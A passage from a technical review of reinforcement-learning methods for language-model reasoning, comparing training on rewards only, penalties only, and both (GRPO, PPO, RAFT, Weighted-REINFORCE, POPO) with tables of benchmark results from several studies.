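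| Success rate on the problem | Averaging over correct rollouts | GRPO | Averaging over wrong rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 4.6 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 95% | 1.05 | 4.6 | 20 |

So a positive-only method of this kind concentrates on hard problems, while its negative-only counterpart concentrates on problems the model has nearly mastered. For a single problem, the scaling does not change which model is best. Davis and Recht think its effect across many problems is hard to predict, and they see no reason to prefer any of these scalings to plain p.

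Deleting the penalties from GRPO and changing nothing else mostly slows learning on problems that the model already tends to get right. In the same idealised setting, if the model solves a problem with probability p, rewards supply a share 1 − p of the expected update and penalties supply a share p. Penalties therefore account for 25% of the expected update on a problem the model solves 25% of the time, and 95% on one it solves 95% of the time.

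GRPO's normalisation gives zero when all the rewards are equal, so Zhu and colleagues trained their one-sided variants on the raw rewards of +1 and −1 instead. The variants they compare with GRPO therefore also differ from it in scale.

### Old rollouts and clipping

Zhu and colleagues sampled answers to 1,024 prompts at a time and trained on them in mini-batches of 256, so they made several updates from each batch. After the first update, the data are off-policy, so the equality no longer holds exactly.

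When training reuses a fixed set of old outputs, repeatedly rewarding them moves the model towards them in smaller and smaller updates, while repeatedly penalising them moves it away with no natural place to stop. *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (2026) proves a version of this for a family of simple models, in which positive feedback alone has a stable resting point if the model can reach its target.

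PPO and GRPO limit the problem by clipping. With the common limit of 20%, a token that started at 1% probability stops contributing to the update once a reward has raised it above 1.2% or a penalty has lowered it below 0.8%. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) finds that the ratio of new to old probability varies most for rare tokens, so clipping removes them most often. It also finds that the clipped update on reused rollouts is almost the same size as an update that uses the same kind of data in a single step, but that their directions differ by about 47°. So an identity about exact on-policy gradients is only a rough guide to what training does.

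### Shared parameters

A real model uses shared parameters rather than a separate score for each answer, so an update on one solution also affects many others. The expected gradients of the two signals are still equal, but random error from a small sample now also affects outputs outside that sample.

In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 32-billion-parameter code model on 25,000 competitive-programming problems, varying the weight of penalties relative to rewards. Entropy collapsed when rewards outweighed penalties. It stayed high when penalties outweighed rewards, but the accumulated change to the model's output layer narrowed towards a single direction. In the smaller model, up to 90% of the total change was in that layer.

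Decugis and colleagues attribute this to how the model represents its solutions internally. Correct solutions resemble one another, so their updates add up and concentrate the model on a narrow set of answers. Failures are much more varied, so their updates largely cancel out, except for a component they share. For these programming tasks, they describe that component as suppressing tokens that are not code. The model learns quickly from it at first, but then has little else to learn.

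Davis and Recht showed that changing the balance of rewards and penalties alters only how much each problem counts in the expected update. Small samples and reused rollouts in a network with shared parameters therefore probably contributed substantially to the collapses seen by Decugis and colleagues. They also found that entropy closely followed the balance of rewards and penalties but did not correlate with pass@100, so high entropy is weak evidence that a model still has many useful ways to solve a problem.

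### Three claims about penalties

Zhu and colleagues found that negative-only training worked surprisingly well, and they credit three properties of the penalty update.

A penalty barely changes the score of a token that the model was already confident in. Suppose a wrong answer contains a token that had a probability of 99%, perhaps an ordinary piece of grammar. The penalty lowers its score by only 0.01. A reward would also raise it by only 0.01, so this protection is not special to penalties.

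If a confident token has nothing to do with the mistake, penalising wrong answers leaves its score unchanged only on average. 99% of wrong answers contain the token, and penalising each of them lowers its score by 0.01. The other 1% contain an alternative, and penalising each of those raises the confident token's score by 0.99. These effects cancel over many answers, but 92% of sets of eight wrong answers contain no alternative, so most training steps lower the token's score slightly and an occasional one restores it.

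Rare tokens are not protected from large updates. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* reports that the gradient from tokens with probabilities below 20% was about four times as large as the full gradient.

**Where the probability goes after a penalty depends on the model's existing probabilities.** As the table of score changes shows, a penalty raises each alternative's score in proportion to its probability. Whether that helps depends on which answers are already likely. Suppose the model gives a common mistake 90%, a rare mistake 5% and the correct answer 5%. With a step size of 1, penalising the rare mistake raises the common one to 96.9% and cuts the correct answer to 2.3%. A single penalty can therefore make the most likely mistake even more likely, although the correct answer still gains on average because the common mistake will usually receive its own penalties.

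Negative-only training updates the model only on wrong answers, so it stops when every rollout is correct, while positive-only training with raw rewards continues. Suppose the model answers "1/2" with 75% probability and "0.5" with 25%, and both are correct. Each rewarded sample still shifts probability between them. The shifts in the scores average to zero, but they get smaller as one answer comes to dominate, so the model tends to drift towards one answer and stay there.

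This improves on the simplest kind of positive-only training, but it doesn't require penalties. GRPO also makes no update when a whole group is correct, and a developer can keep only its positive updates. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses such a method, in which each correct rollout has an advantage of 1 minus the group's average reward, so the advantage shrinks to zero as the group approaches a perfect score.

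In practice, the model nearly always still makes some errors, so negative-only updates continue. Zhu and colleagues report that performance declined noticeably when they ran negative-only training for hundreds of steps. They conclude that the method's built-in protection of earlier knowledge may not be enough for long runs.

### When the right answer has almost no probability

A penalty does little to raise the probability of an answer that the model almost never produces. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of one in a million, and two mistakes have probabilities of about 60% and 40%. Penalising the more common mistake lowers its score by 0.4, raises the other mistake's by 0.4, and raises the correct answer's by 0.000001. With a step size of 1, the two mistakes roughly swap probabilities, and the correct answer stays at about one in a million. Penalising the other mistake next mostly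 swaps them back.

On average, rewards have the same tiny effect as penalties. A single correct rollout would raise the right answer's score by nearly 1, but the model would need about a million attempts to produce one. Davis and Recht note more generally that if neither the model nor the engineer can produce correct answers, no version of policy gradient can make progress. Training on easier problems may help indirectly, because the model uses the same parameters for all problems. A correct solution from a person or another model may also help.

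### Which samples set the direction?

*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* also splits the gradient of a real GRPO update into two parts, one from rollouts with negative advantages and one from rollouts with positive advantages, and measures the angle between each part and the full gradient. The angle was 28.0° for the negative part and 40.5° for the positive part, even though the positive part was larger (122% of the full gradient's size, against 92% for the negative part). The paper concludes that correcting errors largely determines the direction of learning.

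For each layer of the network, the measurement takes the 128 strongest directions in each gradient and calculates the average angle between the two sets. The result doesn't depend on whether an update moves forwards or backwards along a direction, so a gradient and its exact opposite would be 0° apart. It also doesn't depend on how strong each of the 128 directions is.

Ranking the two parts by their ordinary angles to the full gradient might even reverse the order. If the parts are on the same scale and add up to the full gradient, their sizes (122% of the full gradient for the positive part and 92% for the negative part) imply that the positive part lies about 48° from the full gradient and the negative part about 79°.

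The result suggests that, in a real batch, the penalised rollouts contain much of the structure of the full update, and that penalised and rewarded rollouts are far from interchangeable. Part of the gap between them may have a simpler explanation. For example, the batch may contain more wrong rollouts than right ones, or the gap may arise because GRPO weights rewards towards hard problems and penalties towards easy ones. Closeness to the full gradient is also an advantage only if the full gradient is the best direction to follow, and the angle between two gradients can't show whether it is.

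## What happens when a model is trained only on its mistakes?

To compare the two signals directly, Zhu and colleagues used mathematics problems to train one copy of a model only on its correct rollouts and another only on its wrong ones, then tested both. On most tests, the negative-only models scored about as well as models trained with PPO or GRPO, even though their training never reinforced a correct answer.

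### Competition mathematics

The main experiment started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that its developers had already specialised in mathematics. Zhu and colleagues trained it on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition problems, with eight rollouts per problem and a verifier that checked each final answer. They then drew 256 answers to every test problem. These are some of the scores on MATH's own test problems, in percent:

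| Training | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 |
| Positive-only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 |
| Negative-only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 89.6 | 96.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 |

On a single try, every method gained more than ten points, and negative-only training finished less than one point behind PPO. With 256 tries, the negative-only model solved as many problems as the base model. The positive-only model failed on 8.8% of the problems, compared with 3.1% for the base model. It already solved fewer problems than the base model when each was given four tries.

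On MATH, negative-only training made correct answers more frequent without losing the rare ones, but it did not extend the range of problems the model could solve.

The results on two smaller competition tests are more mixed. On a single try, positive-only training scored highest of all on both, with 11.6% against 10.0% for negative-only training on AIME 2025, and 62.6% against 60.9% on AMC23. With 256 tries the order reversed, and on AIME the positive-only model solved 43.3% of the problems, the base model 46.7% and the negative-only model 53.3%. But AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, far fewer than MATH, so these scores correspond to 13, 14 and 16 solved problems, and a rerun could easily change gaps that small.

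On test problems, the negative-only model's entropy stayed close to the base model's throughout training, while the positive-only model's dropped fast. PPO and GRPO fell in between. The positive-only model had the highest share of correct training rollouts and of training problems solved in all eight attempts, but its test accuracy soon levelled off and the other methods overtook it. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the correct answers the model happened to sample.

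The two one-sided methods have the same average update in the ideal case, so the differences between them must come from practical details such as small groups of rollouts and repeated updates on the same batch. PPO and GRPO, unlike the one-sided methods, included a small term that held the model near its starting point, which complicates the comparison with them.

### An ability that rewards failed to bring out

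Qwen3-4B, a smaller and newer model, can answer directly or write out a long chain of reasoning first, depending on a tag in the prompt. With long reasoning on, it solves 94.5% of the MATH test problems on the first try. Zhu and colleagues trained it with long reasoning off to see whether training could bring out an ability the model already had.

Negative-only training raised pass@1 to 94.0%, and GRPO raised it to 93.9%. Positive-only training brought no improvement and made pass@k considerably worse on MATH and AMC23. Zhu and colleagues suggest that positive-only training reinforces whatever the model already does most of the time. In this mode, that means answering without the long reasoning. The result is evidence against dropping the penalties, but not for dropping the rewards, since GRPO, which uses both, also succeeded.

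How the training handles length may also have contributed. The loss in Zhu and colleagues' paper divides each rollout's update by the rollout's length, which breaks the equality between the two signals. Averaged over fresh rollouts, the positive-only update then equals the negative-only update plus the gradient of the average of 1/length. That extra term pushes the model towards shorter outputs, even though it needs to learn to reason at length.

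In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) also saw answers get steadily shorter under positive-only training and longer under negative-only training. They think rewards favour the most efficient route to a correct answer, whereas penalties discourage mistakes without encouraging brevity.

### Does it work on weaker models?

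Zhu and colleagues listed their reliance on Qwen models as a limitation because these models are unusually good at mathematics for their size. The final version of the paper, from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, adds Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In its abstract, they name all three models and report that negative-only training consistently improves on the base model. According to a summary on the website Paper Notes, however, every method made Llama worse, and negative-only training did the least damage. If the summary is right, the headline finding does not hold for Llama, the weaker model.

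An independent test gives a clearer answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and the same Llama model for 300 steps, once on mathematics and once on logic puzzles. Their full training used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and they made the one-sided versions by leaving out either the correct or the wrong rollouts. MATH500 is a set of 500 MATH problems, and SynLogic is a collection of computer-generated puzzles. The scores are in percent:

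| Model and test | Before training | Full training | Positive-only | Negative-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 70.3 | 68.7 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 35.7 | 36.9 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 24.8 | 1.5 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 13.0 | 0.0 |

Negative-only training worked on mathematics for both models, and it did slightly better than positive-only training on Llama. It taught neither model anything on the puzzles, although both could learn them from rewards.

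Wu and colleagues conclude that negative-only training works only where the model is already capable, which they measure by its pass@k before training. *AGPO* (2026), a paper on reasoning and on search advertising at the retailer JD, similarly describes negative-only training as pruning, which leaves a good answer only if the model already had one. The puzzle results fit this account well. Llama's mathematics results fit it less well, because Wu and colleagues class Llama as a weak starting point in mathematics, yet negative-only training still recovered most of the gain from full training.

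The method also partly explains the puzzle result. DAPO normalises rewards within each group, as GRPO does, so penalties supply a share of the expected update equal to the model's success rate. If the model solves a puzzle 2% of the time, training only on penalties removes 98% of the expected update. Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by using raw rewards of +1 and −1. Raw penalties might have done better on the puzzles, but probably not by much, because penalising wrong answers does little to raise the probability of a correct answer that the model almost never gives.

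Qwen's results on mathematics may also partly reflect memorisation, because the model had probably seen many of the test problems before. When Wu and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, it completed the rest word for word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for Llama. Memorised answers would make any method that merely brings out existing knowledge look effective. But negative-only training also raised Llama's score from 60.4% to 67.2% on a set of reasoning tasks called Operation, where neither model could reproduce a single problem, so memorisation can't be the whole explanation.

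Tang and colleagues found further differences between starting models, all of them from the Qwen family or built on it. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on either the positive or the negative signal alone helped, but less than full training did. Negative-only training did match full training on pass@32. Another model had already learned to reason by imitating the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Training on either signal alone made that model progressively worse, while training on both steadily improved it.

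Both methods failed with Qwen3-8B-Base, a general pretrained model. Under positive-only training, the model learned to guess the answer without working it out, and its reward fell sharply before recovering. Under negative-only training, its reward fluctuated without improving, and the model eventually produced garbled text. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the training continually moving probability away from likely tokens, until irrelevant ones become likely enough to appear.

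That failure also makes one of their more favourable findings harder to interpret. Negative-only training scored highest on "discovery", which they measured as the share of short word sequences in a rollout that had never appeared in earlier rollouts. Both new lines of reasoning and nonsense raise this score.

### Keeping a tenth of the reward

Positive-only training did well at small k and negative-only training at large k, so Zhu and colleagues combined them. Their method, Weighted-REINFORCE, reduces the reward for a correct rollout from +1 to +0.1 and keeps the penalty for a wrong one at −1.

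On MATH, it matched PPO's pass@1 of 76.6% and scored 96.7% at pass@256, within 0.2 points of the base model. It had the best or joint best score at every k up to 64. On AIME 2025, it solved 17 of the 30 problems within 256 tries, one more than negative-only training. It also avoided the decline seen when negative-only training ran for hundreds of steps, so even a weak reward seems to stabilise training.

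Weighted-REINFORCE is equivalent to ordinary REINFORCE with a high baseline and a slightly larger step. With rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of 10/11, ordinary REINFORCE gives a correct rollout +1/11 and a wrong one −10/11, which is the same 1-to-10 ratio that Weighted-REINFORCE uses. In the small decision problems that Chung and colleagues studied, a higher baseline also prevented the learner from committing too early. GRPO uses this ratio on problems that the model solves 91% of the time, whereas Weighted-REINFORCE uses it on every problem, including those the model usually gets wrong.

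Zhu and colleagues report results for only one weight, 0.1, and their main comparison doesn't include a run with equal weights. PPO and GRPO also differ from Weighted-REINFORCE in other ways, such as how they calculate advantages. The table of results therefore can't show how much of the improvement comes from the weight itself.

Tang and colleagues varied the weights by multiplying the advantages of either the correct or the wrong rollouts by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DAPO. Heavier rewards made the training score rise faster but reduced entropy and shortened the answers. Heavier penalties had the opposite effects. The results depended mostly on the ratio of rewards to penalties, since doubling the rewards had much the same effect as halving the penalties. Penalties with twice the weight of rewards gave the best results on the validation problems.

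That ratio is much milder than 1 to 10, but the two are not directly comparable because Zhu and colleagues weighted raw rewards, while Tang and colleagues weighted advantages, which already depend on how often the model solves the problem. On a problem with a 75% success rate, DAPO's penalty for each wrong rollout is already three times its reward for each correct one, so doubling the penalties makes the ratio 1 to 6.

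### Which tokens to reward or penalise

A single weight for all penalties treats every token of a wrong answer alike. Tang and colleagues also changed the weight of only the 20% of tokens to which the model had given the highest probabilities, or the 20% with the lowest. The effect on entropy depended on both the kind of token and the direction of the update:

| Extra weight on | Most probable tokens | Least probable tokens |
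|---|---|---|
| Rewards | entropy falls faster | entropy rises |
| Penalties | entropy rises | entropy falls |

Penalising an unlikely token mostly raises the probability of the tokens that were already most likely, as the earlier example of a rare mistake showed. So only some penalties preserve variety, and a training run that penalised many rare tokens could make the model's outputs less varied.

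Tang and colleagues built a method called A3PO on this result. Early in training, it gives extra weight to improbable tokens in correct answers and to probable tokens in wrong ones, then gradually returns to the ordinary weights. They report that it improved three models on five reasoning benchmarks. When they kept the extra weight for too long, performance collapsed.

### Medical questions without a single right answer

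Mathematics suits these experiments because a program can check the answers. In *EAPO*, Zeng, Li and colleagues at Baidu (2026) tested the same one-sided methods on patients' questions in Chinese, which can have many acceptable answers. They trained Qwen3-8B on RJUA, a collection covering urology, and CMD, which covers five medical departments.

The reward combined four measures: whether the answer had the required format, how much its wording overlapped with a reference answer, a second model's score for its relevance to the reference, and a language-model judge's rating of its reasoning. Because this reward did not clearly separate right answers from wrong ones, Zeng and colleagues sampled four rollouts per question and treated those below the group's average reward as negative.

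On CMD, the measures disagreed about which method was best:

| Training | Overlap with reference | Relevance | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training (GRPO) | 0.186 | 0.783 | 0.649 |
| Positive-only | 0.147 | 0.688 | 0.783 |
| Negative-only | 0.194 | 0.792 | 0.544 |

Positive-only training scored much higher with the judge, while negative-only training scored higher on the other two measures. On RJUA the pattern was the same, but the gap in the judge's scores was much smaller, at 0.738 against 0.702.

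Zeng and colleagues take the overlap and relevance scores as signs of greater variety. This is questionable because an answer's similarity to one reference text is weak evidence of how much the model's answers differ from each other. All three measures also resemble parts of the training reward, so each method may simply have improved some parts at the expense of others. The judge's score is arguably the most relevant of the three to a patient, since it is meant to reflect sound reasoning and clinical credibility, but it is still only a language model's assessment.

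The team then tried fixed weights from 0.05 to 5 for one signal while holding the other at 1. On RJUA, the best results came when penalties had five times the weight of rewards. The overlap score was 0.337 with rewards lowered to 0.2 and 0.335 with penalties raised to 5, compared with 0.301 for equal weights. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a reward-to-penalty ratio of about 1 to 5 is best for open-ended questions.

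The evidence for that ratio is thin:

- It didn't reappear on CMD, where relevance peaked at a ratio of 1 to 10 and negative-only training had the joint highest overlap.
- Two CMD runs with the same 1-to-5 ratio had relevance scores of 0.754 and 0.793, a larger difference than the one between equal weights and most of the penalty-heavy settings.
- The comparison of weights left out the judge's score, the one measure on which positive-only training had done better.

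Heavy penalties also made training less stable. Raising their weight to 5 produced the highest training reward in that series, but the reward fluctuated strongly towards the end. Zeng and colleagues designed EAPO to avoid choosing a fixed weight. It sets the weight of rewards at 0.2 times the ratio of the model's current entropy to its initial entropy, so rewards count for less when outputs become too uniform and for more when they become too random.

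On RJUA, EAPO scored 0.664, averaged over overlap and relevance for both a single answer and the best of eight. Negative-only training scored 0.662 and the best fixed weight 0.672, so adapting the weight did not raise the best achievable score, but it did reduce the harm from a poor choice of weight. As the starting weight varied from 0.05 to 0.2, overlap on RJUA changed by 0.011 with EAPO and by 0.074 with fixed weights.

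When Zeng and colleagues repeated the RJUA experiment with a different starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, negative-only training had the lowest average overlap, at 0.246, compared with 0.287 for positive-only training and 0.323 for GRPO. But when they took the best of eight answers, negative-only training scored highest, at 0.359, which shows that the model still produced good answers even though its typical answer was poor.

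### Are many samples worth drawing?

Generating eight or 256 answers helps only if someone or something can pick out a good one. Software can do this for a computer program with a full set of tests or for a proof it can check. A patient with a medical question has no such checker and will normally read one answer. For users like that, pass@1 is the measure that matters, and on it negative-only training was at best about equal to the standard methods. *ResRL* (2026), a paper on a more selective form of penalty, suggests one reason why negative-only training's gains on a single try may be limited. Wrong answers share many tokens with correct ones, so penalising them can also make the correct ones less likely.

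Pass@k can also overstate a model's reasoning ability when k is large. The verifier in these experiments checks only the final answer, and every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would get about 23% of the problems right at least once in 256 tries. Part of a high pass@256 on such a test may therefore come from varied guessing rather than varied reasoning, but a drop in pass@1 would be harder to dismiss.

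All these experiments used models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026, and most were versions of Qwen. Larger models will often have better alternatives for penalties to make more likely, which should favour negative-only training. But they may also make rarer and more varied mistakes, in which case they would learn less from each penalty. None of these studies tested which effect is stronger.

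Variety also helps later training, even if users don't draw many samples. GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of samples with no correct answers, so a model that has lost its rare correct answers can't learn from them later. Negative-only training might therefore be more useful as a first stage than as a complete method. Zhu and colleagues propose using it as a warm-up before ordinary reinforcement learning, but leave the experiment to future work.

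## How close does positive-only training come to full training?

Two experiments found very different gaps between positive-only training and GRPO. Xiong and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems using only its correct rollouts, and it finished 0.2 points behind GRPO. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, ran a similar comparison on a counting task and found GRPO ahead by 8 to 11 points. However, Xiong's positive-only method collected new samples throughout training, while Chaudhry's learned from samples drawn once at the start.

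### A near tie in mathematics

Xiong and colleagues took training problems from Numina-Math, a collection of about 860,000 problems, and sampled four answers to each. They tuned every method separately. To test the models, they measured average accuracy on three mathematics collections, with 16 answers per problem. They left out AIME because its 30 problems gave very noisy results.

| Training | Wrong rollouts | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
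|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | dropped | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | dropped | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | penalised | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | penalised | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | penalised if the group has a success | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ is RAFT with importance sampling and clipping, which PPO and GRPO also use to correct for training on outputs sampled from an earlier version of the model. Importance sampling weights each token by how much its probability has changed since the model sampled it. On Qwen, the two corrections added 3.8 points without penalising bad outputs. The gain depended on clipping, since importance sampling alone did worse than plain RAFT.

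The table also contains a more direct test of penalties than the comparison with GRPO. REINFORCE here used rewards of +1 and −1, along with the same two corrections and no baseline, so it is essentially RAFT++ with every wrong rollout penalised at full strength. Those penalties lowered the score by 2.2 points on Qwen and 3.4 on Llama. REINFORCE still beat plain RAFT on Qwen because of the corrections, so that comparison alone would make penalties look helpful.

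RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO eventually overtook it. The entropy of RAFT++ had dropped quickly by then, which Xiong and colleagues think left it with too few different solutions to learn from.

Raising the clipping limit for rewards from the usual 20% to 28% can partly fix this weakness of positive-only training without adding penalties, because it lets the probabilities of unlikely tokens in correct answers rise further. On Llama, the change kept entropy steadier and improved the later stages of training.

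### When every rollout is wrong

GRPO did better than REINFORCE, although both penalise wrong answers. To find out why, Xiong and colleagues changed REINFORCE one component at a time on Llama and tracked the model's accuracy on the training problems.

The largest gain came from skipping problems on which all four rollouts were wrong. GRPO makes no update on these, whereas REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1 penalises all four answers. Skipping problems with four correct rollouts did little by itself. Skipping both kinds gave slightly better results and steadier entropy. This version, called Reinforce-Rej, matched GRPO in the final tests, with 56.4 on Qwen and 28.5 on Llama. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, added almost nothing.

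A weak model often gets every answer in a group wrong. If Llama solved every problem 13.1% of the time, its average test score before training, 57% of groups of four would contain no correct answer. The real share is higher because problems vary in difficulty. Penalising four failures on a problem the model rarely solves mostly moves probability to other wrong answers.

Skipping all-wrong groups can't be the whole reason for the gain. Subtracting the group's average reward also removes the update from these groups, because every advantage is then zero. Yet Xiong and colleagues found that it did not improve the training reward, and the model drifted further from its starting point. Subtracting the average also treats mixed groups differently from Reinforce-Rej. With one correct rollout in four, Reinforce-Rej gives it +1 and each wrong one −1, while subtracting the average gives +1.5 and −0.5.

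The ablation is stronger evidence against penalising failures indiscriminately than against penalties in general, because Reinforce-Rej still penalises wrong answers at full strength whenever the same group contains a right one.

### Smaller models, bigger swings

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that GRPO is little more than supervised fine-tuning on fresh, graded samples. The supervised version they show to be nearly equivalent makes correct samples more likely and wrong ones less likely, so it includes penalties. They also tested a positive-only version on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Countdown, in which the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. Every method trained on new samples from the current model.

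| Model and task | Positive-only | Rewards and penalties, equal weights | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 51.7 | 55.7 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 75.0 | 76.4 | 78.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 57.3 | 63.1 | 62.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 82.0 | 83.5 | 84.6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 44.0 | 37.9 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 53.6 | 65.9 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Countdown | 56.9 | 54.9 | 56.0 |

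On GSM8K, dropping the penalties lowered the score for all four models, by between 1.4 and 5.8 points, though Samineni and colleagues describe the results as comparable. On Countdown, positive-only training scored higher than full training for two models and 12 points lower for a third, while the fourth, Llama-3.2-1B, scored zero under every method. Each setting has only one score, so it is hard to know how much of the variation on Countdown another run would reproduce.

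### A larger gap in a pre-registered test

Chaudhry's experiment favours GRPO much more clearly. Each problem starts from a range of whole numbers and applies a series of steps. One of the easier ones takes the numbers from 7 to 32, keeps those divisible by 7, triples them, takes the remainder after division by 7, subtracts 9 and asks for the most frequent result. (It is −9.)

Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on at most 100 such problems, updating only a small set of added parameters. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) drew 192 answers per problem from the base model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for several passes. GRPO drew eight answers to each of eight problems at each of its 300 steps, so on the full sets of 100 problems each method drew 19,200 answers.

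Chaudhry registered the hypotheses, predictions and success criterion before any training. Chaudhry gave RFT 27 tuning runs and GRPO a single recipe from earlier work, to avoid comparing GRPO with a badly tuned alternative. The scores are accuracy on 300 new problems, averaged over three runs, with the model always choosing its most probable token. The untrained model scored 67.3%.

| Training problems | RFT | GRPO | Gap |
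|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 |
| 100 mixed | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 |
| 73 that the model sometimes solved | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 |

Only the 10.9-point comparison was pre-registered. Chaudhry added the other two after seeing the test results, but they are more closely matched in sample count, because RFT had only 14,016 rollouts with 73 problems. GRPO answers were longer, and more of them hit the length limit and were marked wrong. Even if every RFT answer cut off at the limit had been right and every such GRPO answer wrong, GRPO would still have led by at least 6 points.

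RFT hardly improved on the untrained model, so the gap between it and GRPO is about as large as GRPO's entire gain. In the mathematics experiment, by contrast, plain RAFT more than doubled the model's accuracy. Chaudhry therefore concludes only that GRPO beats this RFT recipe at this budget, not filtered fine-tuning in general.

### Where the gain came from

Depending on the training set, 56% to 85% of GRPO's improvement came from problems that the untrained model solved at most once in eight tries. On the 100 hardest test problems, the untrained model scored 29%, the RFT models scored 23% to 30%, and the GRPO models scored 41% to 58%.

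Hard problems made up 34 of the 100 problems in the mixed set but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers that RFT learned from, so each pass over the data went mostly to problems the model could already solve. GRPO drew the same number of answers for each problem it sampled and ignored groups whose answers were all right or all wrong. On the mixed set, the share of ignored groups rose from 26–29% early in training to 61–70% at the end, as the problems GRPO learned from changed with the model's ability.

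A developer could get both effects without penalties by limiting how many correct answers each problem contributes and dropping problems once the model has mastered them. Chaudhry suggested that such a limit might narrow the gap but did not test this.

Chaudhry tested a simpler selection, giving RFT only the 73 problems with mixed results in the first eight samples. RFT scored 2.7 points lower than it did with the full mixed set, contrary to the registered prediction that this selection would recover most of GRPO's advantage. The drop is close to the 2.3 points by which a score could change when Chaudhry re-evaluated the same model on a different machine.

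The selection may have thrown away useful data. It removed 20 problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, but at least 15 of them had a correct answer among the 192 samples. For RFT, those rare successes were the only way to learn from the hardest problems.

GRPO made success more reliable but did not widen the range of problems the model could solve. With 64 tries at each of 100 test problems, the untrained model solved 98.0%, the GRPO models about 96% and the RFT models 94% to 96%. These differences are within the uncertainty of a 100-problem test. The RFT models showed no sign of the large loss of coverage that Zhu and colleagues saw with positive-only training at 256 tries.

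### How much do fresh samples explain?

GRPO sampled from its current model 300 times, while RFT sampled only once, from the starting model. Chaudhry therefore added a three-round version of RFT, in which each round sampled from the model produced by the previous one. This version scored 70.1%, closing 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap, or about 30%.

Even this split is approximate, because the three-round version also trained on more correct answers (7,828 against 6,653) and made more updates. And 3.2 points is not much more than the variation between machines.

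The other 70%, or 7.7 points, may not be due to penalties alone. GRPO still refreshed its samples 100 times as often as the three-round version, used a learning rate five times as high and had 5,184 more rollouts, and any of these could account for part of the difference. Xiong and colleagues' RAFT resampled at every iteration and saw far more problems, so their near tie is compatible with Chaudhry's result.

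But positive-only training sometimes falls short of full training even with fresh samples. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained models to pick the correct program from a short list. RAFT scored about 12.6 points below GRPO at all three model sizes, although RAFT also sampled from the current model and made as many updates.

### A positive-only method that beats GRPO

Xu and Fang (2026), in *Improving Reasoning Ability via Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation under Positive Rollouts*, report that Positive-Only Policy Optimization (POPO) does better than GRPO. POPO samples eight answers per problem, discards the wrong ones and trains on the rest. Its best-known result is 36.67% on AIME 2025 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, against 30.00% for GRPO.

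These figures are pass@8, not single-try accuracy, and Xu and Fang say they estimated them from 128 samples per problem. But the figures are exactly 11/30 and 9/30, and an average of 30 such estimates would seldom be an exact multiple of 1/30. The scores may instead count how many of the 30 problems the model solved, in which case the headline result is a difference of two problems.

The results on other tests are more persuasive. POPO's average over five mathematics tests was 0.6 to 3.1 points higher than GRPO's for all six starting models. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, POPO averaged 63.1 and GRPO averaged 61.2. The two largest tests were MATH-500, where the methods tied, and OlympiadBench, where POPO led by 0.9 points.

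One of the six was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Tang and colleagues had found that this model got steadily worse under positive-only training. POPO raised its average from 60.0 to 66.2, level with the best GRPO variant, so positive-only training evidently doesn't have to damage the model.

POPO has several parts that GRPO lacks, however. It keeps a second copy of the model that follows the first one slowly, and it trains the first to keep its internal representations similar to the copy's. It also adds a bonus for entropy. Xu and Fang removed some of these parts from the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and averaged its scores on AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench:

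| Method | Average of the two tests |
|---|---|
| POPO | 37.3 |
| POPO with equal weights for correct answers | 32.9 |
| POPO without the similarity term | 31.7 |
| POPO without the slow-moving copy | 30.9 |
| GRPO | 33.3 |

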